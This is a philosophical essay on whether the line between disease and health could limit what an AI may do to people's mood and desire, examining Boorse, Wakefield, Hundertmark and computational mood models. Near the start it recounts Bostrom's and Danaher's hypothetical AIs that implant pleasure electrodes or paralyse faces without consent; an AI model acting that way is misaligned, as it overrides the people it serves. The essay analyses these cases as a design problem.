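# Disease concepts as a limit on what an AI may do to mood and desire

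## The proposed rule and the terms it depends on

A disease concept is an account of what makes a condition a disease or disorder rather than a normal or merely unwelcome state. Philosophers of medicine argue over these accounts partly because practical decisions depend on them, such as what doctors owe their patients and what insurers should pay for. Disease concepts could also set limits on AI. Suppose an AI system is meant to improve people's wellbeing and can use drugs or electrodes to do so. Its designers need some limit on how far it may change a person's mood or desires. One candidate is the boundary between illness and health, which would allow the AI to cure mental disorders but go no further. Whether that limit would hold depends on what a disorder is and on whether people or machines can recognise one reliably.

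### An AI told to make people happy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it does this by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. When it becomes more capable, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably, so it implants them. Its goal did not require it to ask the sponsor first, and he might well have refused.

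The usual name for this is wireheading: producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in the brain, cut off from anything going well in the person's life. According to the AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook chapter, the word goes back to early writing about wiring electrodes into the brain, and people now use it of drugs too. (AI researchers also use it for a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.)

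The obvious response is to add an exception to the goal. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples of how this fails. An AI told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into a grin. If it is forbidden to interfere with facial muscles, it may stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is changed to happiness itself, it resorts to electrodes and a permanent "bliss loop". In Bostrom's account, understanding what the programmers meant doesn't change what the AI does, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that this assumes a style of AI design nobody has to adopt. The objection has some force now that people instruct AI systems in ordinary language, but even an AI that interprets its instructions charitably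 has to know what people would count as going too far.

One proposed limit, the restoration rule, would let an AI return a disordered mind to normal function but not raise it further. An AI following the rule would treat severe depression until the person functioned normally, but it would not alter the mood of someone who is merely less cheerful than they could be. The rule seems clearly to prohibit wireheading, since hardly anyone thinks permanent bliss is normal function.

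The rule is attractive partly because it spares designers from having to specify a richer goal. The AI Safety Book describes such a goal, which includes friendship, achievement, knowledge and perhaps autonomy as well as happiness. An AI would then need some way to score every available action by its effect on human wellbeing, over lives that each contain about half a billion waking moments (counting a moment as three seconds). The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, raised the same difficulty in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It asked whether doctors should use new drugs only against mental illness or also to transform a melancholic temperament and ease the sorrows of mourning. Past the treatment of disease, it warned, "there seem to be no ready-made or reliable standards of better and worse". The idea behind the rule is that an AI could use the limit medicine already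 has.

### Treatment and enhancement

In everyday speech, to enhance something is to improve it, but the technical sense is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines enhancement as using biomedical interventions to improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Treatment restores or sustains health. Someone who takes corticosteroids for an allergy breathes better, but only as well as a healthy person, so this is treatment.

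Whether an intervention is treatment or enhancement depends on its use, not on the technology. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. An engineer therefore can't implement the restoration rule with a list of banned tools. An electrode implanted to relieve depression is still in the brain after the depression lifts. Whether the next increase in current counts as treatment depends on the patient's condition at that moment, so the AI has to assess the patient before each increase.

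The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three ways of distinguishing treatment from enhancement, each meant to fix problems with the one before. The simplest defers to the health professions, so that treatment is whatever their standards of care endorse and enhancement is whatever they declare outside their business. An AI could apply this by reading clinical guidelines. But the professions have always readily taken on new problems as medical ones, which sociologists call medicalisation, and they share no single philosophy of health for deciding when to refuse. Some writers even hold that medicine has no proper territory beyond what doctor and patient agree on, which would make permanent bliss a treatment if a patient accepted it from a willing doctor.

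A firmer approach appeals to normal function. On this approach, people are healthy if they can do what others of similar age and sex can do, and health care should bring patients back into that range and, within it, back to their own original level. This is much closer to the restoration rule, because a doctor can use physiology and the patient's history to tell when to stop. But a patient's original level can be above the normal range. *Treating the Enhancement Debate* (Roberts, 2014) considers an extraordinarily fast runner who pulls a hamstring. Mending it is plainly treatment, yet it takes him far above normal. In *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* (McGee, 2000), therapists restore a piano tuner's injured hand to normal function and would usually call this a cure, but he can no longer tune pianos. The same problem arises for someone who was always unusually cheerful and whose mood falls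 to the average level after an illness. The AI must either ignore a real loss or raise a mood that is already normal.

Prevention is a harder case for this approach. A vaccine raises a healthy child's resistance to a disease above its ordinary level, yet almost everyone considers vaccination proper medicine. Roberts uses vaccines as a counterexample to the philosopher Norman Daniels, who defends a version of the normal-function line. That seems a little hasty, because *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (Daniels 2000) counts interventions "meant to prevent or cure" disease as treatment. But if prevention is treatment, an AI might raise every healthy person's mood on the ground that very happy people are less likely to become depressed, and this would be wireheading under a medical description. The restoration rule as worded avoids this by allowing no prevention,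 since a healthy person has no disorder to reverse. It would also stop an AI from protecting someone between episodes of depression, at least if that person counts as well during that time.

The most common reply is probably to start from diagnosis. On a disease-based account, treatment addresses diagnosable diseases and disabilities, while enhancement targets healthy systems and traits. Growth hormone is treatment for a child with a diagnosed deficiency and enhancement for a child with normal hormone levels. Preventive measures can count as treatment if they guard against a predictable malady, even when they leave the person better protected than normal. The weakness of this account is that medicine can easily coin new diseases. Cosmetic surgeons already justify their work as relief for diagnosable psychological suffering, and insurers ask for that diagnosis before they pay. The Stanford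 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without a specific theory of disease behind the diagnoses, the medical profession again decides where the line falls, which revives the worry about medicalisation.

The restoration rule borrows from both the disease-based and the normal-function accounts. An AI needs a diagnosis before it may start changing a person's mood or desire, and a standard of normal function to know when to stop. The rule is therefore vulnerable to diagnoses created to justify an intervention and to disputes about what counts as normal.

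### Two errors

An AI that follows the rule can fail people by leaving real suffering untreated because it is not a disorder. Daniels accepts something like this for medicine. As McGee reports his view, treating a shy person with bipolar disorder differs from treating an unhappy husband because doctors can diagnose bipolar disorder. The distinction depends on the condition's medical origin, not the amount of suffering, so it holds even if the husband is more miserable.

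Daniels also discusses a case where this can look odd. Two children will both grow to 160 centimetres, one because of a growth hormone deficiency and the other because of ordinary genes, and only the child with the deficiency gets the hormone. In a passage that appears in The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, Daniels and his co-authors Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler concede that there is something "morally arbitrary" about helping people disadvantaged by disease and not those with a poor but normal endowment. The objection is stronger for mood than for height, because being short is a disadvantage largely because of how other people behave, whereas misery is bad for the person who feels it whatever anyone else does. Roberts gives a psychological example. Many people have low self-esteem without depression, and he thinks it permissible to give them the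 antidepressant Prozac. He assumes the drug would work for them, which trials would have to establish. If it did, the restoration rule would still forbid it unless someone first declared low self-esteem a disorder.

The opposite error is to alter a healthy person because a manual classes them as ill. In psychiatry the manual is often the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. If its criteria covered some people who are only in mourning, an AI that strictly followed the restoration rule would treat their grief. A doctor might notice that the criteria fit badly and withhold treatment, but the AI would not be allowed to, and it could repeat the mistake with every bereaved person it dealt with. Diagnostic inflation, where more people qualify for a diagnosis only because the criteria have changed, would spread the error further.

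If designers widen the definition of disorder, the AI will neglect fewer ill people but meddle with more healthy ones. Narrowing it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, designers would need a definition that matches some real difference between illness and ordinary unhappiness.

### What the rule needs from a disease concept

The proposed rule requires a definition, consistent application, stability while the AI acts, an upper limit, and a moral reason to stop at that limit.

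The need for a definition is clearest in the kind of system Bostrom imagines, in which a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to find a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, to represent it. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes Bostrom's remark that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness". Someone has to define the word, all the way down to operations on a computer's memory. Petersen observes that even "paperclip" is hard to define this way, since it is unclear whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper. "Disorder" is at least as hard. For Christopher Boorse it means, roughly, that some part of the body or mind works less efficiently than is typical for people of the same age and sex. For Jerome Wakefield it means that an evolved function has failed and that the failure harms the person. Language models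 have eased the programming problem, since they already use the word "disorder" competently, but they learned it from people who disagree about what it covers.

A definition is of little use if two clinicians, or two copies of the same AI, apply it to the same patient and reach different verdicts. Medicine can tolerate some disagreement of this kind. McGee favours a pragmatic approach, in which professionals and patients at each institution decide where treatment ends and enhancement begins. That may be sensible for hospitals, but as a limit on an AI it would mean that the AI could alter a patient's sadness in one city but not the same sadness in the next.

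The definition of "normal" needs to be stable because the AI's own work can change what counts as normal. Roberts notes that if "normal" means average, treating everyone below the average raises the average, which justifies more treatment. Suppose five people score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a cheerfulness scale. The average is 6. Raising the two lowest to 6 brings the average to 7.2, so three people are now below it. Raising those three to 7.2 brings the average to 7.92. If the AI keeps going, all five end up arbitrarily close to 10, the score of the most cheerful person in the group, even though the AI never raises anyone above the current average. Designers could instead define normal as the most common level, or freeze the baseline at some date, but they would have to defend that choice. People's expectations can also shift. The President's Council on Bioethics expected the choices of the privileged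 or the avant-garde to change what counts as "normal", often irreversibly.

Some ideas of health set no upper limit. A staff paper of the President's Council on Bioethics cites the World Health Organization's definition, "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". On that definition, anyone without complete well-being is not fully healthy, so an AI could keep "restoring" people more or less indefinitely. Using the best human functioning as the standard hardly helps, because the benchmark for mood would then be the happiest person who ever lived.

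Of the rule's requirements, a moral reason is the easiest to overlook, because medicine's limit on what doctors owe their patients can look like one. Daniels bases this limit on equality of opportunity, which in McGee's summary means that health care should make people "normal competitors". Patients can't demand enhancement beyond that from their doctors, and fair insurance plans may decline to pay for it. This doesn't show that enhancement is wrong, and McGee asks why a person who can pay for it shouldn't have it if the effect on other people's opportunities is negligible. The restoration rule turns the limit on what doctors must do into a ban on what an AI may do, and that ban needs its own argument. Roberts doubts that there is one, because a common level of functioning isn't necessarily the right one. Some people would welcome what the rule forbids. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom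 includes lifelong emotional wellbeing, through recalibration of the pleasure centres, among the prospects of a future he calls very weird but perhaps very wonderful.

Caution is a good argument for some limit on what an AI may do to people's minds, since a powerful AI could make mistakes that nobody could undo. But a defender of the rule who relies on caution alone still has to explain why the limit should fall where disease ends.

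## Disease as below-typical function: Boorse's account and a 2026 alternative

Among philosophers' definitions of disease, Christopher Boorse's looks the easiest to give to an AI. He holds that biology alone determines what counts as a disease, without any judgement about what is good for people. If he is right, an AI could find the limit on what it may do to mood and desire by measuring how well people's minds function, and its designers wouldn't have to agree on what makes a life go well.

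### Boorse's definition

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, starts from the medical axiom that health is the absence of disease, and tries to say what disease is without going round in a circle. His definition has four clauses, which in slightly plainer words are:

- The reference class is a natural class of organisms that share one functional design. In practice this means one age group of one sex of a species.
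- The normal function of a part is what it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
- A member of the class is healthy if every internal part is ready to do all its normal jobs, when typical occasions arise, at least as efficiently as is typical.
- A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping typically keeps people alive, so pumping is its function. Age matters because being unable to walk is normal in a baby but unhealthy in an adult. The species matters because people see worse in the dark than cats do without having night blindness. "Ready" covers abilities a person never needs to use, so someone with haemophilia has a disease even if he never gets cut.

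On this definition, disease is different from misfortune. Being short may spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even in someone whom it protects from smallpox. Boorse maintains this position in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), where he answers Jerome Wakefield's complaint that the theory has no harm requirement.

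### Mood regulation as a function

Boorse left mental health out of the 1977 article because the use of words like "healthy" in discussing it was too controversial, although he assumed that a legitimate idea of mental health must closely match the physical one. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* notes that an "internal part" can be psychological, such as a mental module, so the definition can be stretched to cover mental health. But Boorse's account of mental health relied on psychoanalysis, and *Mental Health Without Well-being*, a 2021 article, asks whether any biostatistical theory of mental health is plausible now that psychoanalysis has lost most of its standing. Anyone who applies the definition to mood therefore has to supply a biological account of how mood normally functions.

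Suppose a system in the brain regulates mood, and typically helps people survive and reproduce by making them eager when there is something to gain, afraid when they are in danger and low after a loss. Boorse's remarks on the thyroid gland suggest how to judge such a system. The thyroid's function is to secrete the amount of hormones the body currently needs, and too much does as much damage as too little. By the same reasoning, the function of mood regulation is to match mood to circumstances, not to produce cheerfulness. The system works badly both in someone who feels nothing at good news and in someone who is elated at a friend's funeral.

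Permanent bliss from an electrode would then be a failure of function. A restoration rule built on Boorse's definition would forbid wireheading because it makes people less healthy, which is a stronger objection than saying it goes further than health requires.

The definition also helps with the unusually cheerful person whose mood falls to average after an illness. Boorse compares a normal man who can't lift a heavy weight with a strong man weakened to the same level by Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Only the second man has a failing part. An AI would likewise look for the failing part instead of comparing the patient's cheerfulness with other people's. For mood this is mostly a hope, since psychiatry has no test as direct as measuring what the adrenal glands secrete.

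### A cut-off that moves

Boorse's definition compares people with one another, so the earlier worry about an AI shifting the standard applies to it. Suppose an AI can score how efficiently everyone's mood regulation works, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The designers set the cut-off at 70, two standard deviations below the mean, so about 2.3 per cent of people fall below it.

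The AI lifts each of these people to exactly 70. The mean rises to about 100.1 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 14.7, so the recomputed cut-off is about 70.7. Everyone the AI has just treated counts as disordered again, along with a few people it had not treated. If it keeps going, the cut-off settles near 70.8. If the AI instead lifts people to the old mean of 100, the cut-off moves to about 72.9 after one round and settles near 75, by which time the AI has treated nearly 5 per cent of the population. Even this effect is much milder than in the earlier example of five people, where the cut-off was the average itself.

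The loop never ends if the designers define disorder by rank. If the lowest 2 per cent are disordered by definition, then once the AI raises them above the people ranked just higher, those people become the lowest 2 per cent and count as disordered, however well they feel.

Defining disease by rank is a poor idea. Hausman's *Health and Functional Efficiency* (2014) describes the philosopher Peter Schwartz's objection that how common a condition is seems irrelevant to whether it is a disease. Hay fever afflicts a large minority of people and is still a disease, while some rare conditions involve slightly poor function and are not diseases. Hausman thinks this objection misses Boorse's real view. He reads Boorse as using statistics only to identify the median level of efficiency, and as counting a part as diseased if it works appreciably worse than that. "Appreciably" refers to distance on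 the efficiency scale, not to how many people fall so low.

On this reading, the loop in the illustration disappears. The AI lifts people from below 70 but not past the median, so the median stays at 100 and a cut-off fixed 30 points below it stays at 70. This holds even if the AI lifts them all the way to 100. The median would shift only if the AI lifted people above it.

But someone has to measure efficiency before finding its median, and Hausman shows that this is hard even for the thyroid. A pathologist can't use statistics to determine whether Jack's overactive thyroid works better or worse than Jill's underactive one. The pathologist needs to know which thyroid makes the body more likely to achieve its goals. A mood questionnaire measures how people feel rather than efficiency, and Hausman says he will leave mental illness aside. The scale in the illustration therefore assumes a measurement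 that nobody yet knows how to make.

A long baseline could also slow the loop. Boorse's four clauses don't include a period for working out what is typical, but he describes diseases as failures to get as far as the rest of the species has been "for millennia". If the generation the AI treats is one per cent of the people in the baseline, the first round of treatment moves the cut-off by less than a hundredth of a point. In practice that blocks the loop, at least until treated generations dominate the baseline. But nobody measured people's moods a thousand years ago, so designers would have to use recent data, frozen at some date, and hope that people at that date were a fair sample of the species.

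### Where dysfunction begins

Keeping the cut-off doesn't show that it is in the right place. Schwartz (2017) calls this the "line-drawing" problem of how to tell low but normal function from dysfunction. Boorse says that how far below the mean the cut-off falls is a matter of convention, and Werkhoven points out that Boorse never specifies the distance. Boorse argues that the exact line usually doesn't matter in practice, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

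That is reasonable for liver failure but less convincing for mood if, as in the illustration, many people lie near the cut-off. Moving the illustration's cut-off from two standard deviations below the mean to one and a half raises the share of people counted as disordered from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent. Whether an AI may alter the minds of those extra people, more than four in every hundred, would then depend on a convention.

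One way to avoid setting the threshold for dysfunction by convention is to ask whether a part does its job at all. Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, puts the threshold at the point where a part no longer achieves the effect that the rest of the organism needs from it. An adult heart has to pump about five litres a minute at rest, however well other people's hearts pump. Such a threshold would suit an AI well, because treating other patients can't move it. But Schramme accepts that somebody must first choose which performance of the whole organism to take as the baseline, since a heart that is adequate for resting may be inadequate for running. This choice is harder with mood, because a mood that is good enough for getting up and eating breakfast may not be good enough for keeping a marriage going. Deciding which level of mood a person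 needs looks much like deciding what sort of life is acceptable.

### Whom to compare with whom

Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, presses an objection that he traces to the philosopher Karen Neander. If a toxin or a change in diet damaged nearly everyone, the damage would become statistically normal and so, on Boorse's definition, healthy. Boorse's baseline for typical function spans millennia, so a recent epidemic would not make an impairment typical. For older epidemics, Boorse adds a clause that he admits is more speculative than the rest, under which any limit on function that environmental agents cause is a disease, however common it is. His example is lungs irritated by pollution. He accepts that, even with this clause, no genetic disease could be universal and much of the decline of old age would be classed as healthy.

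The environmental clause is awkward to apply to mood. Loneliness, bad housing and dull work are part of a person's environment. If they count as environmental agents, an AI could class much ordinary unhappiness as injury and try to remove it with drugs. Otherwise, a society that kept almost everybody miserable for long enough would make misery the norm, and the AI would leave it alone. Hausman's version is based on how a part would work in a "benchmark" environment, one that is widespread, long-lasting and stable. That handles scurvy, because people can't thrive anywhere without vitamin C, but it leaves open which kind of society is the benchmark for mood.

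The choice of reference class is a deeper problem. Kingma argues in *What is it to be healthy?* (2007) that if heavy drinkers are given their own class, their damaged livers become typical for it, so the drinkers count as healthy. Boorse doesn't want that class, but he can't exclude it on the ground that heavy drinkers are ill, because the classes are supposed to determine who is ill.

Boorse's official answer is that a proper class is natural and has a uniform functional design. Kingma argues that none of these terms settles which classes are proper. Diseased people also occur in nature, and some genetic syndromes are so uniform that doctors recognise them easily. "Design" could mean what evolution has preserved, but Boorse rejects evolutionary history as a basis for health, and natural selection also preserves some diseases, such as sickle-cell anaemia. Kingma's test case adds sexual orientation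 to the list of classes, which reverses how the theory classifies homosexuality. *Health as a Secondary Property* goes further and asks why postcode or make of car shouldn't define a class.

The equivalent for mood is temperament. A man who has been melancholy all his life may fall below the cut-off for men his age, yet be typical of melancholy men that age. Whether an AI may treat him depends on which group it compares him with.

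Kingma expects Boorse to reply that age and sex are simply the classes medicine uses, and that using them doesn't make disease a matter of values, just as choosing to build in wood doesn't make "wood" an evaluative word. She accepts this, but concludes that the theory then presupposes its answers to disputed cases. This is a bigger problem for Boorse than for an AI's designers. They can stipulate age and sex as the classes and have every copy of the AI apply them, though they can then no longer claim that biology determined the limit. *Reframing the Disease Debate* (2014) similarly treats the theory as a proposal about how to use the word "disease" rather than an analysis of what it already means.

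### A floor without a ceiling

Once the designers have settled the class and the cut-off, an AI can use Boorse's definition to decide when it may start treating someone, but not when to stop. Boorse counts efficiency "within or above" the central range as normal, so a long-distance runner's unusual heart is healthy. A patient whose score rises from 60 is likewise healthy at either 70 or 140. The definition still rules out permanent bliss, because a mood system that doesn't respond to danger and loss is inefficient. But if an AI could make people much happier the rest of the time while leaving them as responsive as ever to bad events, and this did their survival and reproduction no harm, Boorse's definition would give no reason to call the result unhealthy.

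The designers could tell the AI to stop at the cut-off, the first point at which the patient counts as healthy. That would leave everyone it treats at the bottom of the normal range, and patients mean more than that by recovery. The designers could instead set the target at the mean or at the patient's own earlier level. Boorse's definition doesn't favour any of these, because on his view all levels above the minimum are equally healthy.

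Boorse gives a reason to stop somewhere near normal in his discussion of "positive health", the idea that health is more than the absence of disease. He says that treatments below the norm all converge on one goal, while improvements above it pull in different directions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body allows, so someone has to decide which excellence is worth having, and biological facts don't settle which. Mood seems to work the same way. A person could become more serene or more exuberant but probably not both, and an AI that only repaired deficits would not have to choose between them.

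This is a better reason than general caution for setting the limit where disease ends, but it doesn't justify a ban on going further. It shows that going further requires a judgement about values, which the person whose mood is in question may be quite able to make. Boorse also allows for improvements that sacrifice nothing, perhaps including exercise, and is willing to call the result positive health.

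According to Boorse, a judgement that something is a disease "neither entails nor is entailed by" a judgement that someone needs treatment. Doctors prescribe contraceptives and perform cosmetic surgery without thinking that fertility or a large nose is a disease. A disease may also need no treatment, because it may be harmless or even useful to the person who has it. Boorse connects treatment with illness, by which he means a disease serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating.

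The restoration rule permits an AI to act on a condition if it is a disease and forbids the AI to act if it is not. Boorse denies that disease status justifies either the permission or the prohibition, so the rule could be a bad one even if his account of disease is entirely right.

### The Blueprint View

The Blueprint View, which Hundertmark published in April 2026, seems to offer a way to tell where treatment stops. On this view, a person is completely healthy if they have at least the abilities they would have if all their traits worked as they were selected to work. To apply it, we imagine the person in the same surroundings, but with every trait that has a biological job in full working order, and ask what they could then do. Hundertmark calls this imagined condition the design state. If the person can do less now, the shortfall is a limit on their health.

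A trait has "worked as selected" only if it has done its job without certain bad tendencies, because it was selected partly for lacking them. A pineal gland that releases large amounts of melatonin at all hours is therefore as faulty as one that releases none, and a heart that pumps reliably but burns many times the usual energy is faulty too. Hundertmark assumes for the sake of argument that "selection" includes some processes within a single lifetime, such as learning and the strengthening of some neural connections over others, which would give each person their own design.

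He illustrates the view with shyness. Someone with social anxiety disorder and an introvert may both find company harder than most people do. The anxious person would do better if all their traits worked as they were selected to, so helping them is treatment until they reach that level and enhancement after that. He supposes that the introvert's traits already work as they were selected to, so their difficulty with company is part of their design and any improvement is enhancement.

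This avoids many of the problems with Boorse's theory. Hundertmark doesn't define health by comparing people, so there is no reference class to choose and no cut-off for the AI to push upwards. An impairment remains unhealthy even if an epidemic makes it common. The AI can restore the unusually cheerful patient to their own former level if that level reflected their design. Permanent bliss counts as a dysfunction, because a mood system that produces elation in every situation is like the gland that releases melatonin day and night.

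The line between treatment and enhancement is much harder to apply to mood than these examples suggest. Two people may be equally gloomy, one because some trait has failed and the other by temperament. The restoration rule lets an AI help only the first, so the AI has to find out which person has the failed trait. Hundertmark concedes that this is difficult for minds. Comparison with other people is good evidence of how most bodily organs should work, but learning makes mental designs more individual and such comparisons less reliable. He offers a standard for what an investigator is trying to discover, but doesn't claim to offer a test for it.

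Severe depression is a harder case. Some writers argue that major depression involves no dysfunction. Hundertmark accepts that if a depressed person's traits were all fully functional, that person would be healthy and lifting the depression would be enhancement, but he thinks such a case unlikely. He suggests that sadness, exhaustion and loss of pleasure may be functional reactions to a serious loss, while insomnia and suicidal thoughts may be side effects that involve dysfunction. An AI that took this suggestion literally would try to restore the patient's sleep and stop the suicidal thoughts without changing the sadness. If its only effective drug relieved all the symptoms at once, part of the effect would be treatment and part would be forbidden enhancement.

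The focus on abilities creates another difficulty. A broken leg limits health because the person can't walk. Some low moods also limit abilities, by making it hard to concentrate or take an interest in anything. But a person can be miserable and still do everything they would do in their design state, and on the Blueprint View that person is completely healthy. A defender might answer that feeling pleasure is itself an ability, which Hundertmark's broad notion of ability may allow, though he doesn't discuss it.

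The role of learning is the least settled part of the view, and it matters most for an AI. If learning can shape a person's design, whoever controls what the person learns can shape it too. Suppose an AI rewards a child for cheerfulness for years, until the rewarded habits are the ones that remain. Those habits may now belong to the adult's design, and if the adult later became less cheerful, restoring the cheerfulness would count as treatment. The same reasoning may apply to a child who learned constant fear in a violent home, because the fear was useful there. Calming that person in adulthood might then be enhancement, which the restoration rule forbids. Hundertmark leaves open which kinds of selection set the standard. If only natural selection counts, neither result follows, but he also loses much of his explanation of why each person has their own standard.

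## Disorder as harmful dysfunction: Wakefield's account

Jerome Wakefield, like Hundertmark, judges a mind by what natural selection shaped it to do. But he counts a failure to work that way as a disorder only if it also harms the person. Under this harmful dysfunction analysis, which he set out in 1992, an AI would need evidence that some part of a person's mind has failed, and grounds for thinking that the failure does harm, before it could alter that person's mood.

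### Two conditions and four cases

*Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995) quotes Wakefield's definition of a dysfunction as a mechanism's failure "to perform a natural function for which the mechanism was designed by natural selection". Natural selection has no purposes, so "designed" means, roughly, that the mechanism exists because its effect helped earlier generations to leave descendants. A condition is harmful if a society judges it undesirable. On this account, a condition is a disorder if and only if it involves a dysfunction and is harmful.

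Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, points out that he and Boorse both think every disorder involves a failing part, and that biologists can identify the failure without judging whether it is bad. They disagree about what a function is, though Wakefield thinks their verdicts on particular cases mostly coincide. The disagreement matters in practice to an AI's designers because Wakefield's standard depends on selection in past generations. An AI therefore can't shift that standard by treating people now, whereas on some readings of Boorse it could shift his.

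The two conditions produce four cases:

| Dysfunction? | Harmful? | Example | What the AI does under the restoration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A woman has been in despair for a year, and good news no longer affects her mood. | Treats her until her mood responds to events normally. |
| Yes | No | A man is incapable of low mood, but he has been so lucky that this has never cost him anything. | Leaves him alone, because he has no disorder. |
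| No | Yes | A widower is miserable in the weeks after his wife's death. | Leaves him alone, however much he suffers. |
| No | No | A woman is content, though less cheerful than her friends. | Leaves her alone. |

Wakefield's main aim is to separate mental disorder from normal suffering in cases like the widower's, so that critics have a basis for saying when psychiatrists diagnose too much. An AI that judged by misery alone would treat the widower and the despairing woman alike.

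Because of the harm condition, whether a condition is a disorder depends partly on the society. Lilienfeld and Marino, who reject Wakefield's idea of dysfunction, accept this half of his analysis and conclude that the boundaries of mental disorder vary somewhat between cultures and over time. Two copies of an AI could therefore apply the analysis correctly and still treat identical patients differently, if one works in a society that regards a certain kind of gloom as harmful and the other in one that admires it.

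### What mood is for

To tell the first row of the table from the third, an AI has to know what mood is supposed to do. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse gives one of the best-known answers in *Explaining depression* (2009), which argues that mood regulates how much effort an animal puts into its goals. Fast progress towards something valuable raises mood, and the animal keeps going. If its efforts are getting nowhere, mood falls and the animal stops wasting energy. On this theory, low mood regulates desire as well as feeling. Someone who keeps failing to get a job gradually wants it less and turns to something else. Nesse thinks that if a person can't give up an unreachable goal, low mood can escalate into clinical depression, which he regards as a disease rather than an adaptation.

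Nesse offers several kinds of evidence. Almost everyone has moods, whereas most people never have a seizure or a hallucination. Mood also closely follows how well things are going, and selection produces such close regulation only for traits that matter to survival and reproduction. The most direct evidence would come from people who lacked low mood altogether, just as evidence that pain is useful comes from people born unable to feel it, who accumulate injuries and almost all die by early adulthood. But it would be hard to tell people who can't feel low from people who have just been fortunate, and he says a proper test will have to wait for a drug that reliably blocks low mood.

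A second theory treats mood as an aid to learning. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, give the example of an animal that feeds on fruit trees. If rain makes fruit more abundant everywhere, learning about each tree separately is slow. But repeated pleasant surprises improve the animal's mood. In a good mood it perceives each new fruit as better than it is, so its expectations rise faster and catch up with the supply. A run of bad surprises has the opposite effect and prepares it for winter.

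Some experiments fit this picture. In a gambling task that Eldar and colleagues describe, people's happiness from moment to moment depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won in total. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. In another experiment, people played slot machines before and after a draw in which they won or lost seven dollars. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw and losers preferred the earlier ones, although the two sets paid out at similar rates.

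In the mathematical versions of this theory, as *The pursuit of happiness* puts it, mood is a moving average of reward prediction errors, which are the differences between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. *Navigating Uncertainty* sets out the equations of an earlier model by Eldar and Yael Niv. Its update rule for mood amounts to:

m becomes m + η(δ − m)

Here m is mood, δ is the latest surprise (reward minus expected reward), and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly mood responds. After each update, the model squeezes m to keep it between −1 and 1.

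Suppose that η is 0.1 and that a person's daily reward rises permanently from 0 to 1. Each day their expectation closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the surprises are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. If we ignore the squeezing and any effect of mood on how rewards feel, mood after n days is 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. It peaks at about 0.27 on day 6 and falls to 0.04 by day 30. The reward is the same on both days, but by day 30 the person has come to expect it. Eldar and colleagues argue that moods are most useful if they last only until expectations have caught up, and they cite lottery winners, whose happiness eventually returns to its old level.

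One possible failure under this model is learning less from bad surprises than from good ones, a pattern Eldar and colleagues describe. Suppose good and bad outcomes, worth +1 and −1, are equally likely, and a person's learning rate is 0.2 after good outcomes and 0.1 after bad ones. Their expectation settles around +0.33, although the true average is 0. They are disappointed by 0.33 on average, so their mood stays low even though their life is no worse than anyone else's. An AI that could make the two learning rates equal would cure the low mood without acting on mood directly, which is close to what the restoration rule's supporters would want.

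Equal rates may not be normal, though. Eldar and colleagues note that most people are in mildly good spirits and averse to risk, which could mean people typically learn more from bad surprises than good ones. Swapping the two rates in the example gives the person an average mood of +0.33. If unequal rates are normal, an AI aiming at normal function would have to know how unequal they should be.

Other failures come from the effect of mood on perception. If a good mood makes rewards seem much better than they are, the person gets more good surprises and their mood climbs further, until they expect more than they get and the cycle reverses. Eldar and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism of bipolar disorder, in which people swing between very high and very low moods. *Misperceiving Momentum* reports some support from healthy people with traits related to mania. Their brains responded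 more strongly to rewards when they were in a good mood and less strongly when they were in a bad one.

### Whether induced bliss is a dysfunction

These theories strengthen the earlier argument that permanent bliss from an electrode is a dysfunction, since the person's mood would no longer track anything. They might also supply the upper limit that Boorse's definition lacks. An AI treating a depressed patient would have to stop before the patient's mood became unresponsive to events, or it would only replace one dysfunction with another.

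The argument is an inference from these theories rather than a claim their proponents make. Nesse comes closest when he writes that if mood is useful, people without the capacity for low mood "have a disorder", but he is discussing people who happen to lack it. Eldar and colleagues say only that excessive happiness can lead to maladaptive behaviour.

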